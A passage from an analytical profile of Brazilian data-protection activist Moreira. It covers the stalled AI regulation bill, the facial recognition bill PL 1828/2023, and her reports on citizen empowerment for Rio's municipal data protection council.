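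In their reply, the organisations also criticised how governments buy the systems. They said that in Goiás, newly opened companies with no evident expertise had won contracts worth millions, usually without competitive bidding. They put the cost of Smart Sampa, São Paulo's camera programme, at about R$10 million a month. They wanted an impact assessment, independent studies and public consultation before any government adopted a policy based on facial recognition.

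Their final request was more modest than the one in August. They asked Ribeiro to include "control mechanisms and limitations" in the bill but did not explicitly demand a total ban. This may have been tactical, because the immediate danger was a text looser than the Senate's. The reply did not withdraw the earlier demand, and calling the technology unconstitutional fits a ban better than regulation. Still, a deputy who read only this document could reasonably conclude that the campaign would accept strict rules.

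The vote has since been delayed repeatedly. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported on 9 June that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the agenda, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. In July the Chamber postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that by 1 October the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it.

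The bill was still stalled on 23 November 2026, and no later vote has surfaced. Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, blames a group of deputies aligned with the large technology companies. The columnist writes that the companies object to the risk categories and the copyright rules, and want to delay the bill or, failing that, strip it of substance. Leitão's account of the dispute does not mention police cameras. The campaign had tied the ban to a general AI law, which also exposed the ban to conflicts that have little to do with facial recognition.

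Meanwhile, a separate bill only on facial recognition and other biometric identification has moved ahead. PL 1828/2023, by deputy Rodrigo Gambale, sets general rules for their use by public bodies and operators of essential public services. *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial*, from the Câmara dos Deputados, described the version due for a vote in mid-July 2026. That version would allow facial recognition cameras in stations, trains, streets and public buildings, subject to transparency, data security and respect for fundamental rights. A search for a missing person would need a formal request from a relative or an authority, a fixed time limit and records that auditors could check.

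That version also prohibits "mass surveillance". The reasoning in the May 2024 submission implies that a street camera that compares every passing face is already mass surveillance, so the prohibition's effect would depend on how the law defines the term. The bill has passed from the Chamber to the Senate, which registered it on 1 September 2026, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2023). If the Senate passes it with those permissions intact, police may get the legal authorisation that Moreira said they lacked, and may get it before Congress finishes the law in which the campaign hoped to ban the technology.

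## Data protection council and research work, 2023 to 2026

Since late 2023, Moreira's best-documented work has been as an unpaid member of Rio de Janeiro's Municipal Council for Personal Data Protection and Privacy (CMPDPP). The city created the council by law in August 2021 to help its departments comply with the LGPD. Rio's police answer to the state, not the city, so the cameras that Moreira campaigned against are mostly outside the council's remit. Its members deal with areas such as clinics, schools and public services.

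### How the council works

The council has 22 seats under Prefeitura do Rio's *Decreto Rio nº 50523* (2022), which put the law into effect. Eight belong to the city's executive, legislature, court of accounts and legal office. Civil society, research institutions, unions and business have three each, and the Rio bar association has two. Outside organisations nominate candidates, who submit a CV, a letter explaining their interest and another setting out their proposals. A committee then draws up a list from which the mayor chooses. Members serve two years, and the mayor can reappoint them once. The mayor also picks the chair from the executive's four representatives. The chair proposes the agenda and breaks tied votes.

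Members can propose guidelines, carry out studies, hold public hearings and assess the city's data protection policy every six months. The decree does not let them stop a department from using data or fine it for misuse, so careful handling depends on the departments that hold the data. According to CMPDPP's *Reunião de Instalação do Conselho Municipal de Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2023), Rodrigo Corrêa, the city secretary who chairs the council, described it as consultative at its first meeting, on 4 December 2023. Two years later, city officials called the council a "guardian" of users' rights in Prefeitura do Rio's *The City Hall renews the composition of the Municipal Data Protection Council* (2025).

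Moreira represents Aqualtune Lab in one of the three civil society seats. The mayor named the first members by decree on 1 November 2023, and *Empoderamento cidadão* (2024), by Bakonyi and Moreira, cites that decree as the basis of her membership. Her colleague Arthur Almeida attended the first meeting for the collective. Each organisation has a full member and a substitute. Both may speak, but only the full member votes. Moreira's name is on two of the seven attendance lists found for the period up to December 2025, and Almeida's is on four of the others. The minutes rarely record who argued for what and attribute no opinion to Moreira, so the working groups' reports are better evidence of what she did on the council.

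The council ran six working groups in 2024, and Moreira belonged to three, according to CMPDPP's *5ª Reunião do Conselho Municipal de Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2024). She was co-rapporteur of the group on citizen empowerment with Erica Bakonyi of the Getulio Vargas Foundation, while other members led the groups on health and schools. The health group recommended that staff see only the patient data they need, that patients be able to check who has opened their records, and that the city assess the risks before linking medical systems. The schools group asked for training for teachers, pupils and parents, and for continuous checks on how the city shares personal data with outside parties.

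### The 2024 report on citizen empowerment

The group's task was to advise the city on awareness campaigns for the general public and for groups such as children and older people, according to CMPDPP's *4ª Reunião do Conselho Municipal de Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2024). It was also to suggest places to advertise the campaigns, including public transport and health centres. Bakonyi and Moreira found that existing efforts were mostly lectures, courses, slogans and videos about articles of law or online security. They proposed that the city find out what people struggle with before writing the material.

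They distinguish four kinds of vulnerability, which they take from a book on consumer law by Paulo Khouri:

- **Social:** a person lacks basic social rights or has only a precarious hold on them.
- **Economic or factual:** poverty or other circumstances put the person in a weak position.
- **Technical:** the person lacks specialised knowledge of data protection.
- **Legal:** the person does not know their rights and duties, or how the market works.

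The four can overlap. A woman who applies for a benefit may badly need the money, not understand what the government will do with her data, and not know that she can have an error corrected. A good leaflet would help with the last two problems, but it would not make her any freer to withhold the data. Another of the council's 2024 groups made a similar point when it advised the city to rely on consent only where people have a real choice.

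Much of the report is about public consultations, which the rapporteurs saw as a way to reach people whom public bodies seldom hear from. But according to the research they read, a person can take part only if they know that officials are drafting a rule, see how it would affect them, and have the time and technical knowledge to respond. Citing the US scholars Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong, Bakonyi and Moreira add that a person sometimes also has to be able to mobilise others. Associations, large law firms and public bodies meet these conditions far more easily than individuals do, so they send most of the comments and have more influence.

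Online consultations have not solved this, although they are easier to join. People still choose whether to respond, and those who do tend to be better informed and organised. Specialists send detailed comments, sometimes with technical evidence, while ordinary citizens tend to send short opinions with less support. Regulators may also receive more comments than they can process, or use a consultation to serve aims they already had.

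All of this comes from other people's studies, many of them American, and the rapporteurs give no figures on consultations in Rio. They say they used foreign work because the subject was still at an early stage in Brazil. The mechanism probably works in much the same way in Rio. It also applies to Moreira's own allies. The Rights in Network Coalition took part as an organised group with legal expertise when it sent the Senate detailed amendments to the AI bill. Such a group can speak up for people whom police cameras target, but its submissions do not let senators hear from those people directly.

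Bakonyi and Moreira chose to work through the Naves do Conhecimento ("Knowledge Ships"), a city network of 40 centres that offer free internet access and digital courses in highly vulnerable areas. More than 80,000 people had earned certificates there since 2022. The rapporteurs wanted to talk with residents about everyday problems such as the federal benefits register, digital signatures and scams, then turn the answers into illustrated plain-language booklets and short videos for social media. The network's representative told them that many people do not know what the centres offer, that those who come for fun are hard to draw into courses, and that public security problems sometimes force the centres to close.

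The five formal recommendations are much vaguer than this plan:

1. Promote citizen empowerment continuously.
2. Understand vulnerability as a systemic problem.
3. Widen public calls for participation, and listen actively to the people who respond.
4. Have public bodies, civil society, educational institutions and citizens work together.
5. Set up a working group to document and answer consultations on awareness programmes.

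Only the fifth is specific enough to check easily. None sets a deadline or budget or names a responsible department, and the list omits the plan for the Naves, the best idea in the report.

In March 2025 Corrêa said that the city was arranging to print the 2024 reports and would then put them online, according to CMPDPP's *6ª Reunião do Conselho Municipal de Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2025). The citizen empowerment report is now on the city's data protection website. There is no known evidence that the city carried out the report's recommendations, but the council continued the work with a second group in 2025.

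### Data protection as a right people learn to use

Moreira discussed the same problem in the data protection day interview with Brasil de Fato. She began by distinguishing privacy from data protection. Privacy, the older right, is the right to be left alone, for instance at home. Data protection concerns the information that makes a person identifiable, and its purpose is to let people develop freely. She added that knowledge about groups can lead to discrimination, which is partly why data protection became a fundamental right. Brazil added it to the Constitution in 2022.

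The distinction matters for street cameras because someone crossing a public square cannot expect to be alone, but still has an interest in what happens to a record of their face.

She then compared data protection with consumer law. After Brazil adopted its consumer code, people gradually gained access to their rights, shops displayed information about them, and the Procons (public consumer protection agencies) developed. Moreira wanted data protection to become a similarly "popular" right, one that people understand and use in daily life.

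The comparison with consumer law is good, but it supports more than awareness campaigns. Procons can fine companies, while Rio's council can only advise. Residents can put questions to each department's data protection officer or the city's 1746 helpline, but both are part of the administration that holds the data. Shoppers can also often go to another shop, whereas parents who rely on public education can't choose another city government. If consumer law is the model, people need somewhere independent to complain as well as a booklet about their rights.

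The interviewer said that the federal government had recently gained permission to sell data from its gov.br portal to companies, and asked how people could protect themselves. Moreira listed individual rights, such as seeing, correcting or deleting one's data, but said it was very hard to say how people could protect themselves collectively. She suggested digital literacy, such as knowing whether a website really belongs to the government. This helps people avoid scams, but it does not let them stop the government from selling their data.

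### The 2025 follow-up and a second term

The second group studied how cities could involve communities in data protection. When the council formed it in June 2025, Bakonyi was the only rapporteur and Moreira was a member, according to CMPDPP's *7ª Reunião do Conselho Municipal de Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2025). The cover of the finished report lists both as rapporteurs. At the June meeting, Corrêa also thanked Moreira for taking part in a data protection panel at the Congresso Carioca de Integridade Pública, a conference on integrity in government.

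In *Como os municípios podem envolver a comunidade na proteção de dados pessoais*, Bakonyi and Moreira (2025) identify two common obstacles in projects with vulnerable groups. One is that participants differ so much in schooling, needs and expectations that organisers have to adapt each workshop. The other is distrust, which Bakonyi and Moreira link to earlier experiences, often with the state or the police. The council's work overlaps most with the campaign's on this second obstacle, because someone whom police have stopped over a false match has little reason to trust another public office that asks to talk about their data.

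Some projects the rapporteurs reviewed had made progress by spreading the work over several meetings, starting with simple topics, and finding local partners such as support groups and religious institutions. The rapporteurs also examined Conitec, the federal commission that advises on which medicines and equipment the public health system should adopt. Its consultations let patients describe living with a disease, which adds to the clinical evidence. A city could similarly ask residents what happens to them when a public record is wrong.

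The 2025 report is more openly political than the first. Its rapporteurs blame the prevailing social and regulatory model for perpetuating a "structural perversity", a phrase they take from the philosopher Denise Ferreira da Silva, and they write of "global apartheid". On 10 September 2025 the group met people from local government, civil society and universities, some of whom worked directly with vulnerable groups. This was an improvement on reading alone, but the group still relied mainly on organisations to explain what vulnerable residents need.

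In November 2025 the mayor reappointed Moreira as Aqualtune Lab's full member for 2025 to 2027, with Almeida as substitute, under Prefeitura do Rio's *Decreto Rio "P" nº 626* (2025). The decree names only 19 full members because one union seat and two business seats are vacant. The rules allow only one reappointment, so this should be her last consecutive term.

Moreira took office on 8 December 2025, at the meeting where the council unanimously approved all seven of that year's reports, according to CMPDPP's *9ª Reunião do Conselho Municipal de Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2025). The council planned three meetings for 2026, starting in March. No minutes from 2026 were found, so it is unclear whether the meetings took place or what the city did with the 2025 reports.

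### Research and other posts

Moreira was also one of twelve contributors to Silva and Silva's *Inteligência Artificial e Discriminação Racial no Brasil* (2024), a collection from IRIS, a Brazilian internet research institute, with support from the Mozilla Foundation. The contributors wrote it as evidence for the United Nations special rapporteur on racism, who was preparing a report on AI and racial discrimination. It includes chapters on police facial recognition and on data protection and race, both subjects Moreira works on. The general credits list her affiliation as FGV-Rio, the Getulio Vargas Foundation in Rio, but do not show which contributors worked on which chapters.

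In their introduction, Silva and Silva note that none of the 18 jurists on the Senate's 2022 AI commission was Afro-Brazilian. They add that parties and governments from right to left have supported facial recognition in public places, so a change of government alone is unlikely to end its use.

Another contributor, Ana Bárbara Gomes Pereira, cites a survey in which people in Brazil's lower-income classes had internet access only until the 23rd of each month. The survey provides some of the Brazilian evidence that the citizen empowerment report lacked. Many of the people Bakonyi and Moreira wanted to reach would be unable to take part in an online consultation held only in the last week of the month.

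Moreira was a researcher at Data Privacy Brasil and also held a post at Advocacy Hub when her undated Rio2C profile was written. The profile is the only source found for the dates of these posts. It was written after she left the campaign, so probably in 2024 or later. The start and end dates of both posts are unknown.
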